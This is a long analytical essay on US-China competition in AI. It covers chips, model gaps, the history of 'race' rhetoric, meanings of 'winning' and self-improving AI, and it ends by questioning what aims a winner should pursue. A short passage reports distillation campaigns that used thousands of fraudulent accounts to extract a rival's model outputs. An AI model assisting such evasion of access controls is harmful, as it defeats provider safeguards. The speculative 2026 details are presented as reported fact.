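# Competition with China in AI and what kind of society a winner should build

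## How AI competition with China came to be called a race

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence, and since about 2017 American officials, executives and commentators have increasingly described the competition between them as a race. The phrase "AI race" implies a front-runner, a pursuer and eventually a winner, whether or not the competition has them. Some people who use the phrase mean a contest over the quality of the best AI models, while others mean the supply of chips, the use of AI in factories and offices, or its use in war. In late 2026, each country is ahead in at least one of these contests and behind in at least one other.

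### What the two countries compete over, and who is ahead

Most headlines are about frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A general model can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks, unlike a program built only for chess. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the leading American frontier models, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Two goals beyond today's models come up constantly in talk of a race. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. The second term has become confusing because the White House has used "Super Intelligence", or SI, as its name for all AI since September 2026. Its page *Lead the World in SI*, for example, is about the whole industry and contains no prediction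 about machines smarter than every human.

The event that most unsettled American confidence this year was Moonshot's launch of a model called Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 (July 17 in Beijing). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that together make up the model. Moonshot called it the largest open-weight system in the world, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. The leading American companies keep theirs private. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because its computers could not keep up with demand. Publishing the weights helps a company short of chips because, as Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, other organizations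 can then host the model on their own computers.

On Arena, a site that ranks AI models, Kimi K3 beat the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Early coverage included the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought the gap could shrink to "weeks". American and British government testers later found the model significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months behind the best private models, and more likely six. Mowshowitz also suspected that it did better on benchmarks than in real use, and that Moonshot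 had built it partly by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Other estimates of the American lead in models fall in roughly the same range. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that US government testers placed DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind in April 2026. In November the technology writer Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, gave six to nine months. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. This is the best evidence here that the gap has narrowed, because the same institute made both estimates. The outliers are less informative. PolitiFact's *Trump says the US leads China by a lot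 in AI* quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, saying that China was "nanoseconds" behind, but Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips there. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* cites a research institute's finding that Anthropic's best model led its Chinese counterpart by only 2.7%, but this is a gap in test scores, which can be small even when one model is half a year behind the other. How much half a year matters depends on how fast models are improving, and Mowshowitz points out that more now happens in each month of the gap, even though the gap is shorter than before.

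The American advantage is largest in compute, the computing capacity that companies use to train models and run them for customers. It consists mainly of specialised chips in data centers. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, estimates that training GPT-4, one of the leading models of 2023, took about 25,000 such chips, and that the number could reach millions by 2030. This is why export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, are important. CSIS argues that the controls restrict chips only as a means of restricting AI.

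Ben Cottier and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI made the most concrete comparison in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), a study of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centers in China. They used satellite images of the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw (286 megawatts across four buildings), and Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were installed. They concluded that about 113,000 Huawei chips were in operation, with the combined computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit of comparison. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much. The Horinger estimate is rough, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only an eighth of Colossus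 2. Colossus 2 is also still growing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page listed it at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents on November 27, which lowers Horinger's share from 7% to below 6%. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

National totals are a better guide to the two countries' computing power than single building sites. Wang puts US compute at about seven times China's, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. The gap in new production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. The gap in national totals is probably smaller in part because Chinese companies also use American chips they have bought, rented or smuggled. More legal sales would quickly narrow that gap. In December 2025 President Trump said that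 Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

The United States also leads in investment. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to invest about $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Kyle Chan in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. But China is expanding its electricity supply faster. Wang reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States, and has 39 nuclear plants under construction, while the United States has none. Wang used to think these strengths would win China the longer contest,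 but now thinks the United States is more likely to win, mainly because the gap in chips keeps widening.

Adoption, the use of AI across an economy and its institutions, is harder to measure. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, divides the competition into compute, models and applications. Many observers think China's best chance is in applications. Beijing has pushed AI into manufacturing in particular, and China leads in industrial robot installations, research papers and patents, according to figures in the Washington Examiner. *How China Caught Up on AI* (Campbell, 2026) says China is betting on "scale, speed, and real-world adoption" while American companies pursue breakthroughs. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the same emphasis to both the chip shortage and government policy. This evidence doesn't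 show that China already uses AI more productively, because robots and patents are indirect measures and American businesses are applying AI too.

Military use is the least visible of the four. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to use software to identify people and objects in drone video. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that China's armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. It also found that most of their AI equipment suppliers were private companies founded after 2010 rather than the state's old arms makers. These figures are too old and incomplete to show who is ahead now. The closest thing to a public head-to-head test is in cyber operations, which matter to both soldiers and criminals. Chinese models have improved in this area since early 2025 but have stayed consistently below the American trend, according to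 the US government analysis that The Decoder reproduces.

### How the description took hold

China set the first deadlines in what came to be called a race. In July 2017 its State Council, the country's cabinet, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth about $150 billion. American readers saw a rival announcing when it meant to overtake them. Eric Schmidt, then the executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, predicted that China would lead by 2025, though it did not lead in frontier models by then. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. American speakers repeated the line for years,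 although Russia was not a serious contender.

Congress responded in a defense act of August 2018 by creating the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Schmidt. The commission's interim report of November 2019 treated AI as critical to American military superiority. Its final report, in March 2021, warned that the United States was not prepared to compete in the AI era and could lose its leadership to China within a decade. It also recommended staying two generations ahead of China in the most advanced chips, a more precise goal than most that came later.

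Eighteen months later the Biden administration dropped the limit. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America must hold "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. On October 7 the Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. The controls turned the race from a figure of speech into a policy against China. They could cost American companies sales, and they gave Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips.

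The race was still mostly about chips and military power in general until AGI became part of it in 2024. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay predicting AGI by about 2027 and a government-run project to build it before China did. In November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a standing body appointed by congressional leaders of both parties, made a similar idea its first recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The comparison to the secret American effort that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War implied that one side could get AGI first and that doing so would settle at least part of the competition.

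On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned through problems at length before answering and came close to the best American models of the time at a much lower price. Its app went to the top of Apple's American store. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that shocked the United States into the space race. On January 27, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value, and Trump, one week into his second term, called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. The Sputnik comparison stuck, perhaps because it also suggested how to respond, since the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in space and then worked its way to putting people on the moon.

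On July 23, 2025, the White House put the race in the title of its AI policy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan's first sentence places the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Trump presented it the same day at an event with nearly the same name. "America is the country that started the AI race," he said, and "America is going to win it", according to the White House's *President Trump at AI Summit*. A press release the next day, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), used the phrase "a new era of artificial intelligence dominance". The plan also discusses workers and what AI is for, but its emphasis is on winning the race, as its title suggests.

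The language grew sharper in 2026 as America's estimated lead shrank. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). When China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, blamed American regulation, saying "This is how you lose the AI race" (ANI, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3, Closing AI Gap with US Rivals*).

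In September the race with China became a reason not to slow AI development, even when people competing in it asked to slow down. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Reporters asked Trump about it the next day at a golf tournament in Ireland. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Trump also thought winning would itself help with the risks.

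### A description both parties share

Both parties have treated AI as a competition with China. A Democratic administration wrote the export controls, and the Trump administration kept most of them. In January 2023 the House of Representatives voted 365 to 65 to set up a select committee on competition with China, and its Democratic members publish on their site the testimony in which Chan compares the two countries' models and budgets. Companies also use the language of a race, whether they want tighter rules or looser ones. Anthropic's *2028* argues that democracies should establish a commanding lead by 2028, and credits the present advantage in compute partly to "bipartisan US export controls". OpenAI's Chris Lehane told an audience in March 2025 that whoever wins "ends up building the AI rails for the world". Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* quotes his remark alongside the observation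 that much of the persistent talk of a race comes from inside the industry.

The parties differ over speed. After Trump's remarks in Ireland, the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but warned against losing "our edge in the global competition". Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, called for decisive action to slow the pace of development. Both statements appear in the fuller version of the Associated Press story, *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). The race does not rule out talks with China. In November Bessent described a new US-Chinese dialogue on AI risks that includes no promise to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

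Winning the race has successively meant a lead of two generations in chips, as large a lead as possible, AGI, and global dominance. In Trump's version, whoever wins AI wins, but he doesn't specify what they win. If the United States does win by any of these measures, and its lead lasts long enough to be useful, what would it do with that lead?

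## What "race", "arms race" and "winning" mean

Jake Sullivan, who as national security adviser wanted as large a lead as possible, has since written in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington needs "a clear definition of success" in its technological rivalry with China. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl 2025), Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, says that both parties want to compete vigorously but have no agreement about the end state. Part of the trouble is that people use the word "race" for contests that work in quite different ways.

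### What makes a competition a race

A race has a goal that the competitors share, a finish line that shows when one of them has reached it, and a prize that depends on the order of arrival. Many rivalries lack at least one of these. Most governments would like a larger economy than their rivals, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that "there is no GDP race", because a race needs a clearly defined goal and no level of output ends the contest.

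The race to the moon met all three conditions. President Kennedy announced the goal in 1961, the Soviet Union secretly worked towards the same one, and the televised American landing in July 1969 made the winner clear. Nearly all the prestige went to the first country to land. The United States sent its last crew to the moon in 1972, and the Soviet Union never sent one.

An arms race is a reciprocal build-up in which each state seeks military superiority over the other and reacts to the other's gains. It has no finish line. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union did in 1949, but the contest continued with hydrogen bombs, missiles and eventually tens of thousands of warheads. Treaties slowed the build-up, and it largely ended when the Soviet Union collapsed. Sometimes neither government wants an arms race. In what scholars of international relations call a security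 dilemma, one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, whose response leaves both less safe.

Ordinary economic rivalry is milder. Airbus and Boeing have competed for the same customers for half a century, and both still sell aircraft. Second place can be profitable, and a rival's growth isn't in itself a threat.

US-Chinese competition in AI has some features of all three, but it is unclear whether the two countries share a goal. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), writes that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win" and that the stronger talk of a race comes almost entirely from the West, while China may be pursuing different goals. He does see a race to AGI among companies, most of them American. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) counts two races, one among a handful of companies and one between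 the superpowers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think a race to AGI had begun by mid-2025, because governments were investing relatively little in the best models, researchers still moved between countries, and companies gave away many of their models. Moonshot has since given away Kimi K3, which would be strange in a winner-take-all race.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the race has no finish line. The White House invoked the moon landing in its AI Action Plan ("Just like we won the space race"). Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, reply that the moon landing was a single event, while military AI is a growing stock of capabilities with no last item. They say a country could win such a contest for good only by conquering its rival, by destroying the rival's ability to do AI research and then monitoring it continually,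 or by threatening it with annihilation until it submitted. They argue that if officials have that in mind, they should say so and let the public debate it.

AGI is the obvious candidate for a finish line, but it would work as one only if the first country to reach it could stop the others from following. Kahl notes that people don't agree on what the term means, and a country that met one definition would keep improving its models.

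Some prizes do depend on rank, though they tend to be short-lived. Graylin reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the top model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. The atomic bomb is the best example of rank mattering, though not equally at all times. Sam Roggeveen writes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that the Second World War would surely have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. It's less clear that coming second, third or even fourth made as much difference in the Cold War.

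"Arms race" fits the military part of the competition better than the whole. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called military AI a race in which "speed wins", and American export controls and China's drive to make its own chips already look like move and countermove. But governments could count each other's missiles once they had satellites. Before that, in the late 1950s, Americans were alarmed by a "missile gap" that turned out to be in their favour. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI can't easily be counted, so each side may reach its own conclusion about who is ahead. Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of a race could create an unnecessary security dilemma, in which each government takes the other's spending as evidence of aggressive intent. Most of the money, however, comes from private companies that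 hope to sell something, so measured by spending, the competition is mostly an economic rivalry that includes an arms race.

### Know-how that spreads

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI differs from a running race because know-how spreads, so the leader's progress often helps those behind. Google published the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, in 2017, and the much smaller OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 on Llama, a model that Meta had released openly, and Meta then reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had made R1 so good. Know-how can also spread without the leader's consent. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns in which DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

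Their most telling example involves almost no leaked information. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering, and said little about its methods. Researchers had long suspected that giving a model more time to think would give it new abilities, but they didn't know whether this would work at scale. Once o1 had shown that it did, competitors could focus on an approach they knew worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

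Arbel and Tokson concede two counterexamples: stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which chipmakers use to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Leaders in both fields have stayed ahead for decades because of industrial capacity, enormous investment and tacit manufacturing knowledge, which a rival can't learn from a research paper. AI techniques spread more easily, through publications, paid access to models and the hiring of researchers.

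The lithography example weakens their case more than they acknowledge, because the most advanced AI chips depend on lithography. Their own distinction suggests that a lead in models should be short and a lead in compute long. Kahl finds roughly this, with a gap of months in models and probably years in chips. Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also argues against durable leads, but it measures the gap in test scores instead of time. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months.

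The gap that the UK's AI Security Institute measures has narrowed since early 2025 but is still about half a year. It presumably persists, even though know-how spreads easily, because the leaders keep producing more. Any one advance gives an advantage for a few months, but the United States has stayed ahead for years by making the next one. Showing that each advance is temporary, as Arbel and Tokson do, therefore doesn't quite show that the overall lead is temporary.

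Their claim that racing ahead speeds up rivals also depends on what the leader does with its models. OpenAI's competitors learned something from the release of o1. If a company kept its best model for internal use, competitors would learn less from it and would have to rely more on theft, which might well succeed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means being able to keep out the best-resourced state attackers.

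### When a small lead could grow

The most serious reply to Arbel and Tokson concerns AI that does AI research. If each model can help design a better successor, the leader's progress speeds up and a rival a few months behind falls further back. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord counts this among the dangers of self-improving AI because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that a country whose AI systems ran their own research might keep its advantage for years "or indefinitely".

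Ord's mathematics helps define "speeds up". A common model of self-improvement is dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the AI's capability, k is a constant, and r describes how strongly current capability drives further progress. If r is 1, growth is exponential and capability doubles at regular intervals. If two countries follow the same exponential curve nine months apart, the ratio of their capabilities stays constant. The ratio widens only if r is greater than 1, so that each doubling takes less time than the last.

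Taken literally, the equation then gives infinite capability on a finite date, which Ord doesn't expect. One likely limit on growth is the generation time, the time it takes to get from one system to its improved successor. Some improvements take seconds, better training methods take months, and a replacement for today's lithography would take decades. Generation times could therefore fall a long way without getting close to zero. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate for a while, settle into a steady but much faster exponential, and finally level off.

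To see how this could affect a nine-month lead, suppose that each generation of AI takes three months and doubles capability. The leader is then three generations ahead, and its AI is eight times as capable as the rival's. In month 0, the leader's AI takes over the research and cuts the generation time to one month. The rival gets the same speed-up when its AI reaches the level the leader's had in month 0.

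| Month | Leader's generation | Rival's generation | Leader's capability as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 32 |
| 6 | 9 | 2 | 128 |
| 9 | 12 | 3 | 512 |
| 12 | 15 | 6 | 512 |

The rival is nine months behind in every row, but by month 9 that lead contains nine doublings instead of three. After that the gap stops growing, and the rival catches up only if the leader's progress levels off. The multiples shouldn't be taken too seriously because, as Ord points out, there is no agreed scale for intelligence, and the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another.

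Arbel and Tokson anticipate this reply. They expect diminishing returns, as in most technologies, and therefore expect rivals to catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. Some of the technical literature supports caution. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that gains over a few generations don't by themselves imply sustained acceleration. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) says an intelligence explosion requires AI to improve itself faster than new ideas become harder to find. Researchers still disagree about whether a shortage of compute would prevent one.

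Arbel and Tokson also think that the final limits will be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, where China may have the advantage. They are right about electricity, but if chips run short first, the United States has the advantage because it has several times as much compute. Secrecy also matters. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models closed laboratories, where the gains from self-improvement build up inside each organization, and open ecosystems, where they pass between groups. The disagreement is about whether know-how spreads faster than the leader's research accelerates. The history of the transformer and o1 can't settle that, because people did most of the research then.

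### Five meanings of winning

In the proposal for a new Manhattan Project, winning means reaching AGI first. It would be hard to tell when this had happened because there is no agreed test. The most likely evidence is a company's announcement, followed by months of argument. The win would last until a second country reached AGI. Graylin notes that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely even if an American one achieves superintelligence. At the current gap between American and Chinese models, that would take less than a year. Being first would also not settle who owns the AI, whose work it replaces or who receives the income.

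A lasting lead is easier to verify if whoever claims it specifies in what respect, by how much and for how long. The 2021 commission's goal of staying two generations ahead in chips mostly meets that standard, unlike "dominance". The same evaluator should also repeat the measurement in the same way, as the British institute has done with models. Such a lead lasts as long as the leader keeps renewing it. As a national goal, it concerns only the distance between two countries, so America could achieve it by slowing China down, without any change in American life.

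A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that only this goal could make AI a true race, because reaching it would end the contest and losing would be a disaster.

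Whether any country could gain a decisive advantage depends largely on nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. They also describe the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat these methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems aren't networked or easy to disrupt through cyber operations. A government that believed it had a decisive advantage could hardly prove it without risking a nuclear war.

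Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a small lead would give a country a decisive advantage. If AI advances through many levels of capability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. The rival could steal the leader's model, sabotage its data centers or even attack them. Self-improvement might produce a big enough gap, but nobody would hold the advantage unless they could control the resulting AI.

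Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the consequences with a small game in which two countries each choose whether to race. A country scores 4 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. Each scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the other country does, even though both countries end up worse off than if both had held back. They then lower the score for a mutual race to 1, because of the dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3, because a decisive advantage is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

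This is true only in a narrow sense. Under the revised numbers, racing scores the same as holding back if the other country holds back, and still scores higher, 1 to 0, if the other country races. A cautious government could therefore still choose to race. The paper's better argument against racing is that it makes the other country more likely to race too.

A decisive advantage might last indefinitely, and it would leave more undecided than any other kind of winning, because the winner could spread free elections or abolish them. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes leaders who treat the values that AI will carry as a by-product of technical superiority. On that view, better technology brings a better society without anyone having to choose it.

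David Sacks has offered a more commercial test. In July 2025, when he was the White House's AI czar, he told an audience in Pittsburgh that if American companies had "say, 80% market share" in five years, "it means we won", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. If Huawei had 80%, he said, America would have done something very wrong. The test usefully sets a number and a date, but sources differ on what the 80% refers to. The trade site MeriTalk quoted Sacks on 80% of global compute. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, quote him on 80% of the world using the American "tech stack", the combination of chips, data centers, models and standards.

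The United States could pass one version of the test while failing another, depending on what is measured. Kahl estimated in November 2025 that about 75% of the world's high-end AI compute was in the United States or run by American companies, so the country had nearly passed on that measure already. Measuring which models people use can give a very different result. Four of the six most used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese, according to Graylin, though OpenRouter is only a slice of the market.

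Sacks has also used other standards. In August 2025 he welcomed that five big American companies were "vigorously competing", which, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), suggested that domination by a single model was far-fetched. Eleven months later he warned that America was in danger of losing because Kimi K3 had topped a coding leaderboard, as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported. Leaderboard rank is a poor measure of market share and an even poorer measure of a decisive advantage.

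A lead in market share lasts until customers switch. Arbel and Tokson think customers will switch readily because AI products have few network effects (a product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it, like a telephone). Data centers are harder to replace. Market share also doesn't determine what customers do with the technology. Kahl concedes that American AI could help an authoritarian government survive by making it more efficient.

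The last meaning is getting the most from adoption at home. Mathew Burrows, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, thinks the ability to deploy AI at scale matters more than having the best model, and Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* describes a marathon rather than a sprint. Wang would rather speak of the need to "win the AI future" than of a race, and for him that includes more power generation, a revived manufacturing base and companies that know how to use the technology. Success would show up as higher productivity and widespread use in ordinary firms, schools and hospitals. It might last longer than the other kinds, since a rival can't copy a trained workforce the way it can distill a model. This meaning also comes closest to describing a society, but a country could use AI everywhere and still let most of the gains go to a few owners, or use it to watch its workers.

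### Five races instead of one

Kahl and Jim Mitre keep the word "race" but divide the competition into five in Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* (2025). Their list is wider than most American definitions of winning:

1. The race to innovate, which is the race to AGI. The United States is ahead, but narrowly, and Kahl and Mitre doubt that being first will prove decisive.
2. The race to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. American agencies buy slowly and don't get early access to the newest models, while China requires its civilian and military sectors to work together.
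3. The race to bring AI into the economy while managing the disruption. China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to Kahl, and the United States about 35,000.
4. The race to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centers and models. American companies go where the customers are, which tends to mean rich or populous countries. China offers poorer ones "good enough" systems with subsidised infrastructure.
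5. The race to the bottom, in which both countries cut corners on safety. Kahl and Mitre want both to stay out of it.

CIO Dive lists Sacks's three elements of winning as out-innovating the competition, building the most AI infrastructure and having the biggest AI ecosystem. These cover the first and fourth races well but barely address the others.

The division makes it easier to see how each country could be ahead. Kahl took the idea further in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), which predicts an "asymmetric" AI bipolarity. American companies would lead in the most advanced services, while Chinese companies would spread cheaper technology around the world and build AI into machines and factories. Kahl thinks selling advanced American chips to China makes this outcome more likely.

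But the first four contests don't have finish lines either, and Kahl describes competition as "more verb than outcome". The fifth is what the competitors give up to do well in the other four, so it isn't really a separate contest. Only the third deals directly with what happens to people at home. There Kahl and Mitre recommend retraining, updated labor laws and stronger unemployment benefits, which would help workers through the change without specifying what it should lead to.

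### A nine-month lead

Suppose an American company finishes a much better model on January 1, and its Chinese rivals, working entirely on their own, would need nine months to match it.

If they do take nine months, they catch up on October 1. Until then, the company can sell something nobody else has. It can also use the model to find and fix flaws in American software before anyone in China has an equally good tool, and to help develop the model's successor. The armed forces might not benefit from the lead at all. Graylin reports that certifying a model for national security use can take over 12 months, and that American planners reportedly used a 20-month-old model for recent operations in Iran. A power plant or chip factory begun on January 1 would still be under construction in October. Congress could pass a law on taxes or working hours in nine months, but it would have little time to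 find out whether the law worked.

Rivals might instead catch up in four months, by May 1, because the release showed them what to aim for, as happened with DeepSeek after o1. The company would still have time to sell the model and repair the most important software, but the lead would be five months shorter for anyone who had planned on nine. If the government had set aside all nine months to test the model before using it, its rivals would have an equal model from May while its own was still being tested.

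The rivals might also never catch up. They could run out of compute while the leader's research kept accelerating, or the leader could use its advantage to stop them. In either case there would be time for the certification, the factories and several attempts at the law, and China would no longer be a reason to hurry.

In January nobody knows which of these will happen. The leader learns how long its lead was only when the rival catches up, so it has to decide how to use the time before knowing how much it has.

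## The argument that the aims are neglected

A country that must decide how to use a lead before it knows how long the lead will last has good reason to start early. Several critics of the race think American leaders have hardly begun. Their complaint concerns aims, meaning what a society should use AI to bring about: how it should arrange income, work, power and liberty. Step by step, the argument runs:

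1. A lead in AI is worth having for what it lets a society do or avoid.
2. Its worth therefore depends on what the winner would build with it, and on how much worse a rival's lead would be.
3. American debate gives far less attention to what the winner would build than to getting ahead.
4. The choice of aims cannot safely wait until the lead is secure.

The conclusion is that Americans should argue about the aims now, and that the aims should limit how the country competes. The second demand goes further because it rules out some ways of winning. For example, if one aim is that citizens can still remove their government, then putting the best AI under the control of a few officials is unacceptable, even if it is the fastest way to win.

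Premises 3 and 4 need evidence because they are claims about what people focus on and how quickly choices become hard to reverse. Premises 1 and 2 depend more on reasoning, and some examples and a little arithmetic can test them.

### "Then what?"

The essayist Gwern Branwen puts the challenge most bluntly in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*. Branwen supposes that the United States races and gets AGI a year before China, or two at most, and asks, "Then what?" China's leaders would now know that AGI is possible, and would start a crash program with whatever they could borrow, steal or imitate. For about a year, America would have millions of AGIs to itself. It could use them to hack Chinese AI programs on a massive scale. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, or license the technology to China to buy it off. Or it could do nothing and enjoy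 a year of economic growth above 10% before the Chinese systems arrive. Branwen wants anyone who secretly favours one of these plans to explain who would carry it out, and why a future government wouldn't choose something easier.

Branwen doesn't accept asking the AGIs for a plan as an answer, because clever advice won't help if people are unwilling to carry out any of the workable plans. This seems too quick, since better advice might reveal an option that isn't on the list, such as a reliable way to verify a treaty. But a government that raced on that basis would be betting that such an option exists.

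Branwen compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, which the United States began because it feared Germany would get the atomic bomb first. Germany surrendered before the first test in July 1945. Branwen argues that the project's leaders should have asked "then what?" as soon as it was obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. Instead they finished the bomb, which guaranteed that other countries would want one, above all the Soviet Union. The mathematician John von Neumann had a plan to keep the monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union immediately. Branwen grants that this might have worked in theory but says it was never going to happen.

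The comparison works in that the original reason for racing disappeared and the race went on. It is weaker as evidence that asking the question would have helped, because some people did ask. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to think about international control of the bomb. A committee of the project's scientists in Chicago warned of a nuclear arms race in June 1945. The next year the United States proposed international control at the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Things might have gone better if the people in charge had asked earlier.

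Branwen's question is also mostly about what to do with China. An American government could have a good plan for that and still not know what should happen to people who lose their jobs to AI.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, asks something closer to that in *The Race to What?* (2026). He published the essay on September 13, the day after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. It replies to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in particular to the claim that companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. If they slowed by more, Amodei argues, Chinese projects could pull ahead, which "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

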